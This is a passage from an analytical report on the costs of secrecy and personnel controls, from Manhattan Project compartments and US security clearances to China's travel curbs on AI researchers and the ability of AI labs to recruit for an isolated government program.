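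Compartments do the most harm when one team's discovery can overturn another team's plans, as happened with the plutonium bomb. In the autumn of 1943 John von Neumann, a mathematician and expert on explosions, visited Los Alamos as a consultant and saw small implosion experiments that had attracted little interest. He argued that the method could work with less plutonium or uranium than the main design, which fired one piece of material into another like a gun. By early 1944 the laboratory's leaders were taking implosion seriously. That summer, measurements by Segrè's group showed that a plutonium gun would fail because the chain reaction would start before the pieces came together. The project expected enough uranium for only one bomb by the summer of 1945, so without implosion its plutonium would have been useless. Exploratory AI research is probably more like the work on the plutonium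 bomb than like running a uranium plant.

A manager who divides a project into compartments has to guess which tasks are independent, and the guess may be wrong. When leading theorists met at Berkeley in the summer of 1942 to discuss how to build a bomb, they considered the question settled after two days. They preferred the gun design and paid little attention to implosion. A manager relying on their judgment could reasonably have put implosion in its own small compartment, and von Neumann might then never have seen the implosion experiments.

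## What do clearances and communication controls cost when staff are free to quit?

American weapons scientists now live in ordinary towns and can resign when they like. Their employers mainly control what they know and whom they tell, so these workplaces show the drawbacks of clearances and communication controls without fenced housing or bans on leaving. In a normal year the drawbacks seem modest. New staff wait months for permission to do the job they were hired for, but most of those who settle in stay.

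### Working under a clearance

An applicant for secret work fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, relatives, debts, drug use and foreign contacts. Investigators check records and interview people who know the applicant, and an adjudicator then decides whether to grant the clearance. Staff who work with nuclear weapons designs need a Q clearance, the Department of Energy's equivalent of Top Secret. Only US citizens can get one, which rules out many people with the right skills.

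The most sensitive work happens in secure rooms. Staff leave their phones outside, and the computers inside are air-gapped, meaning their network has no physical connection to the internet. Looking up a paper or public code can mean walking to another room. Staff must submit articles and talks for review before publication, and report foreign travel and close contacts with foreigners. Some posts, especially in intelligence agencies, also require polygraph tests.

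### The wait to start

The time these rules take up each day is hard to measure, but the wait for a clearance is easier to count. In the last three months of 2025, contractors' staff waited an average of 227 days for a Top Secret clearance and 156 days for a Secret one, excluding the slowest tenth of cases, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). ClearanceJobs also reports a newer average for Top Secret that includes every case. It is 243 days, including 97 for the investigation and 126 for the adjudicator's decision.

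Officials also publish shorter times. The Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q2 Personnel Vetting QPR*, a government progress report, gives 57 days for Top Secret cases, the fastest in over a decade. But that covers only the investigation, and again only the fastest 90 per cent of cases. Jones's *DCSA Processing Times*, a post on a job board's blog, puts the government-wide time from start to finish at 205 days in late 2025. According to ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026), this is lower than the contractors' figure partly because it includes a great many military recruits.

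In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that 86 per cent of the clearance timeliness data it had checked at seven agencies was inaccurate or incomplete, and that much of the data Congress and the public had seen since 2020 understated the wait. GAO also found that initial Top Secret clearances took longer and longer between 2022 and 2025. But the backlog fell by 56 per cent during 2025, to about 117,000 cases, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR*.

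Salaries at Los Alamos give a rough idea of what the wait costs. Los Alamos National Laboratory paid $2 billion in salaries in six nearby counties in fiscal year 2025, according to its *2025 economic impact report* (2026), and the Albuquerque Journal puts the laboratory's staff at 16,487. The average is therefore about $121,000 per employee, or slightly more because some employees live outside those counties. At that salary, a 243-day wait costs about $81,000.

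The laboratory's director, Thom Mason, puts its normal turnover at about 800 people a year, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). If all 800 replacements waited 243 days and did no useful work, the laboratory would waste about $65 million a year, or 1.2 per cent of its budget. The real loss is probably smaller, because some recruits already have clearances or don't need one. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2005) also reported that most weapons sites gave waiting staff unclassified work when clearances took one to two years. But the estimate leaves out benefits and delays to projects. It also uses waiting times for defence contractors, although the Energy Department makes its own decisions on Q clearances. The loss would rise in proportion to pay, so any proposal to clear AI researchers would need to take their salaries into account.

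Unclassified work solves only part of the problem, because newcomers to the most specialised weapons jobs also need two or three years of on-the-job training, and they can't begin the secret part without a clearance. Managers said in 2005 that they therefore needed to hire replacements two or three years before experienced staff retired.

The wait may also lose candidates, though probably few of those who receive an offer. From 2018 to 2022, candidates accepted between 80 and 93 per cent of the weapons sites' offers, according to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2024). Those who refused cited pay, location or slow hiring, so the sites lost at most one offer in five to hiring delays of any kind. Nobody counted the people who never applied because they disliked the rules.

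### Do cleared staff leave?

Most of the weapons sites lose staff at about the same rate as the rest of the federal government. The table shows the lowest and highest annual attrition among the six sites for which GAO gives comparable figures. The figures cover all employees and include retirements, which made up from a quarter to more than half of departures.

| Fiscal year | Lowest site | Highest site | Federal government |
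|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 5.5% | 11.2% | 6.7% |
| 2019 | 5.9% | 10.9% | 6.9% |
| 2020 | 5.4% | 6.9% | 6.2% |
| 2021 | 5.6% | 10.4% | 6.9% |
| 2022 | 9.0% | 12.4% | 8.3% |
| 2023 | 5.3% | 8.2% | 6.5% |

In 1945, plant operators at Oak Ridge were leaving at a rate of 6.6 per cent a month. A modern weapons site loses roughly that share of its staff in a year.

It is harder to say whether cleared engineers leave less often than similar engineers elsewhere. The annual separation rate in American professional and business services was 58 to 65 per cent in these years, but that figure includes temporary and seasonal workers. When one weapons contractor included its temporary staff, its separation rate more than doubled, to about 25 per cent.

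All six contractors told GAO that they struggled to compete on pay and benefits, since private firms can offer bonuses and stock options. Two also said they lost people because competitors offered more remote work, which they couldn't match, partly because their work was classified. Secure rooms have probably become a bigger disadvantage in recruiting as other employers have let people work from home.

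Some of the worst recent vacancies have little to do with secrecy. The Energy Department's Office of Environmental Management, which oversees the clean-up of old nuclear sites, had 45 per cent of its posts vacant at the end of fiscal year 2025, as Barber reports in *Environmental Management brain drain grew worse in 2025, GAO finds*. Of the 409 people who left in 2025, 312 had accepted the Trump administration's offer of continued pay if they resigned, according to the American Nuclear Society's *GAO*. Almost half of those who left had critical jobs in fields such as engineering and physical science.

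### Los Alamos after the Wen Ho Lee case

Security at the weapons laboratories tightened suddenly in 1999, after officials suspected Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos, of giving nuclear secrets to China. The espionage case collapsed, and in September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one charge of mishandling secret data. The laboratory had a second scandal in May 2000, when staff noticed that two hard drives of weapons information were missing. Someone found them behind a photocopier in June.

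The Energy Department brought in polygraph tests for key staff and stricter rules for everyday work. In Salon's *Secret costs* (2000), the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson wrote that he had heard from people at Los Alamos that their computers no longer had floppy disk drives, which made it hard to work on a project on more than one machine. They also had to turn off their computers and lock their safes whenever they went to the bathroom. As a result, some staff could not run programs they needed if these took longer than the time between bathroom breaks, according to *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* (Baker and Hamilton, 2000), a review that the energy secretary had requested from two former members of Congress.

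The new rules also forced foreign scientists to stop unclassified research at places such as Fermilab, a physics laboratory in Illinois that does no weapons work, according to UPI (2002).

Baker and Hamilton concluded that events had "devastated morale and productivity" at Los Alamos and had already made it harder to attract and keep talented people. They based this on interviews and visits and gave no figures for output or resignations. They blamed the combined effects of the Lee affair, the hard-drive investigation and a recent fire, so the new rules were only part of the cause. Much of the damage they describe sounds like fear of prosecution, since FBI agents were working in the offices, prosecutors were questioning scientists before a grand jury, and some staff had taken out second mortgages to pay their lawyers.

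That fear was also bad for security. People who might go to prison for a mistake have a reason to hide it, and Baker and Hamilton warned that staff would stop volunteering information about lapses. One employee told them he would have been inclined to work with the security office a year earlier, but now he was scared. They recommended ending the department's "zero tolerance" policy.

A later commission on science and security also thought the response had gone wrong. Its chairman, John Hamre, wrote in *Science and Security at Risk* (Issues in Science and Technology) that many of the measures were "simply misguided or misapplied". Scientists had come to believe that security officers cared more about demonstrating compliance than protecting secrets, and the officers did not trust scientists to protect secrets without detailed rules. Hamre wanted strong protection for the few places that held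 real secrets and much lighter rules everywhere else.

There is less evidence that people left in large numbers. An employee told Baker and Hamilton that the emphasis on punishment had driven away half the laboratory's computing scientists in three years, but this was an anonymous remark at a meeting. According to GAO, Los Alamos reported in July 2000 that computer scientists were leaving at twice the rate of other workers. The dot-com boom was then near its height and they could easily find well-paid work, and the laboratory proposed better pay as the remedy. In Route Fifty's *Energy labs tighten up* (2000), Douglass Post, who led about 100 weapons scientists at Livermore, blamed problems with recruitment and retention on low morale, nearby Silicon Valley employers and slow clearances, among other things.

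Annual turnover among staff with critical skills averaged only 3.9 per cent across all eight weapons sites from 2000 to 2003. This is weak evidence against an exodus, because GAO had no data from Los Alamos for 2000 and 2001 or from Livermore for 2000, the places and years in which one would expect to see it.

### Does polygraph screening work?

The scientists at Los Alamos strongly opposed the polygraph tests. The Energy Department asked the National Research Council to review the science, and the resulting report, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), gave the scientists considerable support. It called the evidence for the tests' accuracy "scanty and scientifically weak". Screening is especially difficult because the examiner isn't asking about a particular event. The report noted that a question such as whether someone has ever revealed classified information is so broad that an honest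 person may not know the true answer.

Screening can also flag far more loyal employees than spies, because spies are rare. Suppose a program tests 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies, and the test catches 80 per cent of the spies and wrongly flags 16 per cent of everyone else. It would flag eight spies and about 1,600 innocent people, so only about one in 200 of those flagged would be a spy. Managers would then have to investigate the 1,600 loyal employees or remove them from secret work.

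Examiners can reduce false alarms by making a polygraph test harder to fail, but then more spies will pass. Tests that raise few false alarms miss most serious violators and still flag some truthful people, according to the National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening*. In October 2006, the Energy Department stopped testing staff unless it had a specific cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009). For seven years, the earlier screening had angered scientists the laboratories needed, with little evidence that it protected anything.

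### What does keeping secrets do to people?

Most psychological research on secrecy concerns private matters such as affairs and addictions. According to Columbia News' *Keeping Secrets*, Michael Slepian, a psychologist at Columbia University, surveyed 1,000 people and found that they kept an average of 13 secrets, five of which they had never told anyone. Columbia Magazine reports that he thinks the main burden of secrecy is loneliness rather than the effort of hiding things.

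Secrets at work differ from personal secrets because an employer imposes them and usually shares them with a group. *Secrets at work* (Slepian, Anicich and Halevy, 2024) reports seven studies of such secrets, with 12,211 participants. The most relevant study used a 2016 survey of US federal employees. Of the 8,419 respondents in the analysis, 35 per cent had access to national security secrets or had recently been asked by their agency to sign a nondisclosure agreement.

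On a five-point scale, employees with secrets reported 0.06 points more stress than other staff at the same agency and found their work 0.13 points more meaningful. Both differences are small, at about 6 and 15 per cent of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people's answers vary. When the researchers allowed for rank, tenure and other characteristics, the difference in stress hardly changed but the difference in meaning fell to 0.07 points, so some of the extra meaning probably came from having a senior job. Secrecy had no consistent effect on overall job satisfaction.

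In another of the studies, researchers asked 592 British and American workers about 3,046 secrets, some of which they no longer had to keep. Compared with former secrets, current ones made people feel slightly more isolated, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and raised their sense of status by about a seventh, but did not directly increase stress.

Secrecy may not deter many applicants either. More than 770 people read job advertisements, some of which described the work as highly confidential. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, people who read the confidential advertisements expected more isolation, but also more status and meaning, and they did not expect more stress.

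Given these results, secrecy alone is unlikely to make most employees miserable. But the federal survey covered only people still in their jobs, and only 39 per cent of those invited completed it. It also put people who had signed a single nondisclosure agreement in the same category as people who spent every day in a secure room. Nearly all of these employees could presumably go home to friends and family in the evening, and many could discuss their work with colleagues. Strict compartmentalization would prevent some of those conversations, and working at a closed site would separate employees from most of their friends.

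### Why do many specialists stay for decades?

Long careers are common at the weapons laboratories. In 2003 staff with critical skills were about 47 years old on average and typically retired at around 60. These long careers do not show that people get used to the controls, because veterans, like the voters in Chelyabinsk-65, are the people who did not leave. In 2024 the director of Sandia, another weapons laboratory, said that departures were concentrated between three and seven years after hiring, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2024).

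Belief in the mission is part of the explanation. Baker and Hamilton thought that many scientists had chosen Los Alamos because its work mattered to the country, and in the federal survey, people doing secret work found their jobs slightly more meaningful than others did. But mission can't explain why attrition changes so much from year to year. It rose at all six sites between 2020 and 2022, when Americans were quitting their jobs in record numbers, and fell at all six in 2023. The weapons mission hadn't changed, and the security rules probably hadn't changed much. The government let the sites raise pay in the middle of 2022 and credited this with the drop in attrition, but attrition also fell elsewhere.

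Job security seems to matter most when other jobs look risky. Officials partly attributed the low number of departures at three sites in 2020 to economic uncertainty during the pandemic.

Los Alamos is remote as well as secret, so some staff would have left even if the work had been public. A laboratory executive told state legislators that recruits from coastal universities were not always happy in northern New Mexico (Mencinger, 2025, *Los Alamos National Laboratory says it's planning another hiring blitz in FY2026*). The laboratory also grew by 5,000 people in five years in an area with little spare housing.

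The laboratories also have equipment and problems that a physicist can't find elsewhere. This attracts people, but it also leaves them with skills that few other employers need, and the available figures can't separate the two effects. The computer scientists at Los Alamos in 2000 are the closest thing to a test. They had the same employer and mission as their colleagues, and some of the best computers in the world, but their skills were in demand elsewhere and they left twice as often. Better job offers were probably not the only reason, since the new restrictions on computers may have annoyed them more than most.

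## Which controls on AI researchers already exist?

The computer scientists who left Los Alamos in 2000 were free to take a better offer anywhere. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that some of China's leading AI researchers now need official approval to travel abroad, even for a holiday. American and British AI companies have tightened control over what their staff may know and publish, but they can still travel and resign.

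China's controls on AI researchers range from advice to a legal prohibition, though news coverage often treats them as a single travel ban. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from unnamed sources.

| Date | Who it affects | What it requires | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Leading AI founders and researchers | Avoid the United States and its allies; report any trip | Unnamed sources |
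| March 2025 | Key staff at DeepSeek | Hand over passports to the employer | Unnamed sources |
| March 2026 | Two founders of Manus | Stay in China | Unnamed sources |
| May 2026 | Leading AI staff at private firms | Get official approval before travelling | Unnamed sources |
| July 2026 | Companies that send technical staff abroad | Obey limits linked to prohibited exports | Official text |
| 15 September 2026 | Citizens who break technology-export rules | Stay in China, if a ministry so decides | Official text |
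| 28 September 2026 | Spouses and children of some executives | Get official approval before travelling | Unnamed sources |

The dates for measures that rest on unnamed sources are those of the press reports, and the measures themselves may have begun earlier.

### From advice to approval

At the end of February 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* says that the warnings came from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province, and that there was no official ban. People could still make absolutely necessary trips, but they had to report their plans before leaving and tell the authorities afterwards what they had done and whom they had met, according to The Standard's *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security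 concerns*.

Companies can find it hard to ignore advice from officials whose goodwill they need. One founder of a major AI start-up cancelled a trip to the United States in 2024 on instructions from Beijing. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, declined an invitation to an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, but his reasons are less clear. The duty to report may also discourage some permitted contacts, since researchers who must later list every meeting have a reason to skip any that would be awkward to disclose.

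In March 2025, two months after the R1 model made DeepSeek famous, the technology publication The Information reported that High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, was holding the passports of key employees, especially in research and development. NDTV's *DeepSeek asks staff not to leave China, takes away passports* says this was to prevent them from leaving the country without approval. The story relied on three anonymous sources, according to The Verge Today's *DeepSeek engineers have handed in their China passports*. The Decoder's *China's Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* notes that nobody had confirmed whether the company or the government gave the order, or how many people it covered. DeepSeek had about 130 employees at the time.

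In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that Chinese government agencies had extended travel restrictions to people at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek who did advanced AI work and whom they considered strategically important. These people needed approval before any trip abroad (Bloomberg Law, *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms*, 2026). The rule covered founders, researchers and executives, but Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, notes that it was unclear whether officials chose people by seniority or by role.

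The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that top researchers at several companies are surrendering their passports. The claim that passport surrender has spread beyond DeepSeek is doubtful because the article attributes it to Bloomberg, which described only a need for approval to travel, and dates the DeepSeek episode to 2026 instead of 2025.

Bloomberg reported on 28 September 2026 that the latest extension requires the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives to get travel approval too, even for short trips. Two of Bloomberg's sources said that agencies had already told several specialists about the requirement, according to InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site that quotes the report at length. *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令 嚴防AI技術外流* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese summary, says that the rule was not a blanket travel ban and that it was unclear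 whether it covered the relatives of everyone under restriction. Officials reportedly plan to add more people to the list over time.

China has long restricted travel by key university researchers, nuclear scientists and executives of state-owned companies, and sometimes by their relatives, according to 吳 (2026), in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*. Officials now apply similar rules to private companies. Including relatives strengthens the control, because an executive who gets approval for a conference abroad is more likely to come back if the rest of the family can't follow.

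### What the official rules allow

The clearest legal text is State Council Order 841, which took effect on 15 September 2026. Most of it has little to do with AI. According to Song and Guan (2026), two lawyers who analysed it for the Chinese firm Han Kun, officials said it mainly filled gaps in the rules on citizens' safety abroad, the entry of foreigners and agencies that help people with travel documents.

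Article 4, the most relevant to engineers, allows the commerce ministry and other State Council departments to stop a citizen from leaving China if that person has violated rules on export control or technology transfer, or other regulations, in a way that may endanger the country's industrial or technological security. These bans have no fixed term, while bans on two other grounds, document fraud and crimes abroad that endanger national security, last six months to three years. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) prints the Chinese text with a translation.

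Song and Guan conclude that officials cannot use Article 4 against someone merely because of their occupation or employer; there has to be a violation. CISTEC, a Japanese centre for information on export controls, reads the article more broadly, as clearly allowing bans wherever national security may be at risk. The wording supports Song and Guan's reading, since each of the three grounds starts from an offence or violation. But an older law, in force since 2013, already let State Council departments stop citizens from leaving the country if they might endanger national security or interests, so a ministry that could not prove a violation might still be able to act.

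A violation may also be easy to commit. Song and Guan advise companies to consider whether cloud storage, remote access or even conversation could count as sending controlled technology abroad. They recommend extra checks when a core team relocates or an employee joins a foreign competitor. Under Article 3, border officials may ask for documents and electronic data to verify why someone is travelling, and may stop anyone who lies from leaving. They could presumably stop a researcher for that alone if he described a job interview in California as a holiday.

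Article 6 requires the authorities to give a banned person written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision, unless telling the person could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Officials who regard a researcher's knowledge as a security matter could easily invoke that exception, and the researcher might then not learn of the ban until they are at the airport.

The approval system that Bloomberg described is different. It reportedly selects people for the importance of their work, which is close to the kind of restriction that the lawyers Song and Guan say Article 4 does not permit. They also say the order creates no new general requirement to seek permission before leaving. The system must therefore rest on some other authority, or on informal pressure.

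The distinction affects what happens at the border. Song and Guan explain that when public officials travel without their employer's approval, it is generally an internal disciplinary matter. Border police stop someone only after a competent authority has formally imposed a restriction and notified them. If the same holds for AI staff, an engineer who needs approval but still has a passport might be able to board a plane and be disciplined later. Holding the engineer's passport would prevent the trip without a formal ban.

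Separate rules on outbound investment, in force since 1 July 2026, apply to companies. They restrict "dispatching technical personnel across borders", foreign training and technical guidance in connection with prohibited exports, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. A company therefore can't get round a ban on exporting a technology by sending abroad the people who know how to build it.

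It is hard to predict how strictly officials will use these powers. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, said outsiders would know only once there were cases, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). An open-ended ban under Article 4 could continue after someone leaves the job, as Soviet travel refusals did.

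### Manus and the reasons for the controls

The order's first article gives only broad official reasons, to safeguard "national sovereignty, security, and development interests". Press reports give more specific motives. According to *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025), officials feared in 2025 that AI experts abroad would reveal confidential information about China's progress, or that a foreign government would detain executives and use them as bargaining chips. The fear of detention had a precedent. In 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese technology company Huawei, at the request of the United States, and she could not go home for nearly three years.

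They also worried that American companies would buy Chinese technology. In 2025, Meta agreed to pay $2 billion for Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for their users. Manus began in China but had its headquarters in Singapore, so a sale could transfer its technology and team to an American owner without any theft.

In March 2026 China's economic planning agency summoned two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible violations of foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave the country, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report based on three people with knowledge of the matter. Both men lived in Singapore. In April officials demanded that Meta undo its purchase of the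 company, and InternetUA quotes Bloomberg as saying the government eventually forced Meta to do so.

Later that month, the planning agency and other departments told leading AI firms, including Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance, to refuse American investment unless they had clearance, according to The Next Web. A month later, Bloomberg reported the approval rule for private-sector staff and linked the Manus deal to officials' growing worry about losing technology and talent. The order of events fits this, but the travel advice and the DeepSeek passports came about a year earlier, so the deal can't explain them.

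The case also shows that exit control works only on people who are in the country. The Manus founders became subject to it when they returned for a meeting. Other Chinese founders living abroad may now hesitate to accept such an invitation.

These controls protect the knowledge of well-known companies and are not evidence that China is running a secret AI program. Alibaba and DeepSeek sell their services openly and release many of their models for anyone to download. A government has a commercial reason to keep their best engineers in the country, whether or not it is hiding anything else. As a side effect, the same rules could make it harder for foreign inspectors to meet those engineers.

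### What Western AI companies restrict

Western governments control exports, classified information and people with security clearances, but a researcher at a private AI company is usually free to leave for a better job, as the Australian Institute of International Affairs notes. The companies have focused on limiting what each employee can see and what outsiders can learn.

OpenAI divides some of its work into what staff call tents. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that people developing its o1 model, code-named Strawberry, had to check that a colleague was in the Strawberry tent before discussing the model in shared office space. One person told the newspaper that "you either had everything or nothing". The company had also begun keeping some of its technology on air-gapped computers, blocking internet connections that nobody had specifically approved, and requiring fingerprint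 scans for certain rooms. It sped up these changes after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of building that model partly by copying the outputs of OpenAI's models.

This compartmentalization is closer to that of Los Alamos than Oak Ridge, because people inside a tent apparently know what they are building and can discuss it with one another.

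Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has put much of its effort into protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In May 2025 it announced that access to the weights would require authorisation from two people and that it would limit how fast data could leave the systems holding them. These controls make it harder to steal a very large file, but they do little to stop an engineer from taking knowledge of a training method to another employer.

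Publication has slowed too. When OpenAI released its GPT-4 technical report in March 2023, it declined to disclose the model's size or how it was trained, citing competition and safety. In April 2025, seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists described to the Financial Times a tougher review process and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One said he could not imagine the company now publishing its research on the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Google DeepMind said its new policies would preserve researchers' ability to publish. The company still publishes a great deal, so the embargo mostly delays or removes the results that competitors would find most useful.

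Some employers also restrict where people may work next. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had barred some of its British staff from joining competitors for up to a year after they left, while continuing to pay them. Its engineers could still leave the country, and their knowledge would be somewhat out of date by the time a rival could hire them. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not enforce most such agreements.

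In the Australian Institute of International Affairs article, the Oxford doctoral researcher Alexander Yen opposes copying China's controls but would let governments ask for something in return when the public pays to train strategic talent. He suggests waiting periods between jobs, repayment clauses and a duty to report later employment. The duty to report would resemble the mildest of China's measures, though under Yen's scheme people would presumably know the terms before accepting the training.

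### Have the controls changed where researchers work?

Nobody seems to have measured what China's controls have done to hiring, emigration or returns. The approval rule became public only in May 2026, and the authorities have not published a list of the people it covers. The Next Web suggests that the rule could eventually affect several thousand researchers, but does not explain the estimate.

Two migration figures in the coverage don't measure the effect of these controls. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one researcher had made the opposite move. That imbalance built up over many years, mostly before officials restricted anyone at a private AI company. The Next Web reports that migration of AI talent to the United States has fallen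 by 89 per cent since 2017, but most of that period also came before the controls. At the same time, the Trump administration has made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers, while China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers large research grants.

The remaining claims about the restrictions' effects are predictions. Damien Ma, director of the research centre Carnegie China, said in May 2026 that "carrots are more important than sticks" in keeping talent, according to Nusca. Bloomberg, as quoted by InternetUA, suggested that ambitious specialists might have to choose early in their careers between staying in China and leaving. Yen thinks the restrictions may help China keep key people but warns scientists considering a return that they could lose the freedom to leave again.

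These predictions are compatible. Suppose 100 leading researchers a year would otherwise move abroad, and the approval rule stops 80 of them. China still ends up with fewer top researchers if the rule leads more than 80 equally able people to stay abroad or to emigrate before they are restricted. A count of departures from Alibaba or DeepSeek would show the drop in departures but not those losses.

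China has attracted prominent researchers when it had something to offer them. Song-Chun Zhu, an AI scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, moved in 2020 to Beijing, where a lavishly funded institute supported ideas that had been marginal in the United States. Yen adds that Zhu's Chinese identity had become a source of suspicion in America. Zhu moved before the restrictions on private AI staff, and a researcher with a similar offer today would have to weigh the risk of not being able to leave China.

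Any deterrent effect would probably appear first among students choosing where to take their first job. Most of them can still leave because officials do not yet consider them strategically important.

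## Would AI engineers join and stay in an isolated program?

An isolated program would have to recruit from AI researchers, who are very well paid and change employers often. In the United States, a large share of them were born abroad. Some would probably join if they believed in the work and couldn't do it anywhere else, but the program would struggle to get everyone it wanted.

### Pay and job changes

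Anthropic's staff cost $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $106,920 per employee per month, according to *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026). That is about $1.28 million a year, more than ten times the average salary at Los Alamos. The figure covers all employees and probably includes shares as well as cash. An employee paid at that rate who did no useful work during a 243-day wait for a clearance would cost about $850,000 over that time.

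Pay in China is lower but rising quickly. The top packages reach 20 million yuan a year, or about $2.8 million, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). An engineer quoted in 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* said ordinary researchers now expected at least two million yuan, twice as much as a year earlier. Employers are paying for what researchers call recipes: the right model size and data mix, and the tricks that make training work. People learn these through failed experiments that can cost tens of millions of yuan each. One headhunter thought only about 200 people in China could lead large-scale pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model.

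High pay has not stopped people from leaving. Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, according to figures cited in *AI人才天价薪酬背后* (宁明亮, 2026). In September 2026, a researcher whose package at Meta was reportedly worth more than a billion dollars left after one year.

The same article says that researchers at Anthropic have a median tenure of only 0.8 years. This is mostly the result of growth rather than high turnover. Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150 per cent, so for every 100 researchers at the start of the year there were 250 at the end, and at least 150 of those were new. The median would therefore have been under a year even if nobody had resigned.

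Many researchers move to direct competitors. *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能* (钟钧渤, 2026) reports that about 50 went from OpenAI to Anthropic or Meta in a year, and cites an estimate that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to join Anthropic as Anthropic's were to join OpenAI. In China, nearly 70 specialists left the team that builds ByteDance's main models, and about 30 of them joined Tencent. A recruiter quoted in *字节腾讯阿里AI人才大迁徙* (任雪芸, 2026) thought ByteDance stood out mainly because it employed so many AI staff.

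These Chinese moves happened while officials were tightening limits on foreign travel. Such limits keep a researcher in the country but don't stop her from changing jobs. A secret program would also have to forbid resignations or give people a reason to stay.

### How many could get a clearance?

American security clearances normally require citizenship, and much of the AI workforce comes from abroad. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the security firm Gladstone AI, cites a senior researcher at a leading American laboratory who put the foreign-born share of its researchers at "well over 50%". The researcher added that a fairly high proportion of employees were Chinese nationals.

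Other evidence is consistent with this estimate, though much of it covers small groups. When Meta announced its Superintelligence Lab in 2025, it named 11 researchers, all of them immigrants and seven born in China, according to *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025). An unconfirmed list of 44 team members, leaked anonymously a few weeks later, showed that half were from China and three-quarters were first-generation immigrants, according to Neowin's *Meta's Superintelligence team staffed by 50% Chinese talent, 40% ex-OpenAI*. Across Silicon Valley, about 70 per cent of college-educated technology workers were born outside the United States, according to Lawfare.

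Country of birth overstates the problem, because many immigrants become citizens. The citizenship of new PhDs is a better guide to future recruits. Lawfare also notes that people without US citizenship earn most American doctorates in AI-related fields.

Suppose 600 of a laboratory's 1,000 researchers were born abroad, and half of those 600 have become citizens. The other 300 can't get an ordinary clearance. If vetting rejects 100 of the remaining 700, and half of those who pass refuse to move to a closed site, the program gets 300 people. That might be enough for a small team, but the process doesn't select for ability.

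Harris and Harris want the government to work around this by expanding the Limited Access Authorization, an existing scheme that lets national laboratories use some foreign staff. They also want a faster clearance process that checks more sources. But they believe China's security services pressure researchers through relatives in China, and vetting designed around that fear would probably reject many of the Chinese-born researchers the scheme was meant to let in. It might also deter some eligible researchers from applying.

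A Chinese program would have less trouble with citizenship. The Carnegie Endowment study behind the 30-to-1 migration ratio above used papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to trace where researchers had studied and where they worked. More researchers educated in China were building careers in the country, according to IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026). The share of Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States had also risen over three years.

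That rise may not last. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell by 80 per cent in the latest year alone. More were still arriving than leaving (Fortune, 2026), so the total could keep growing for a while. An American program could recruit immigrants who arrived years ago and have since become citizens, but fewer are arriving now.

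### Two proposals for an American project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* (chapter *IV. The Project*) that the US government would take charge of building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He expected this to be under way between late 2026 and 2028. He thought the leading companies would merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, perhaps through defence contracts, and that a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location.

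Aschenbrenner expects the project to involve "extreme vetting", constant monitoring, work in a secure room and "reduced freedom to leave". He says little about why people would accept these conditions. He presents the project mainly as a prediction, though he also argues that the alternatives are worse. In November 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which would be unusual for a company about to merge into a state project.

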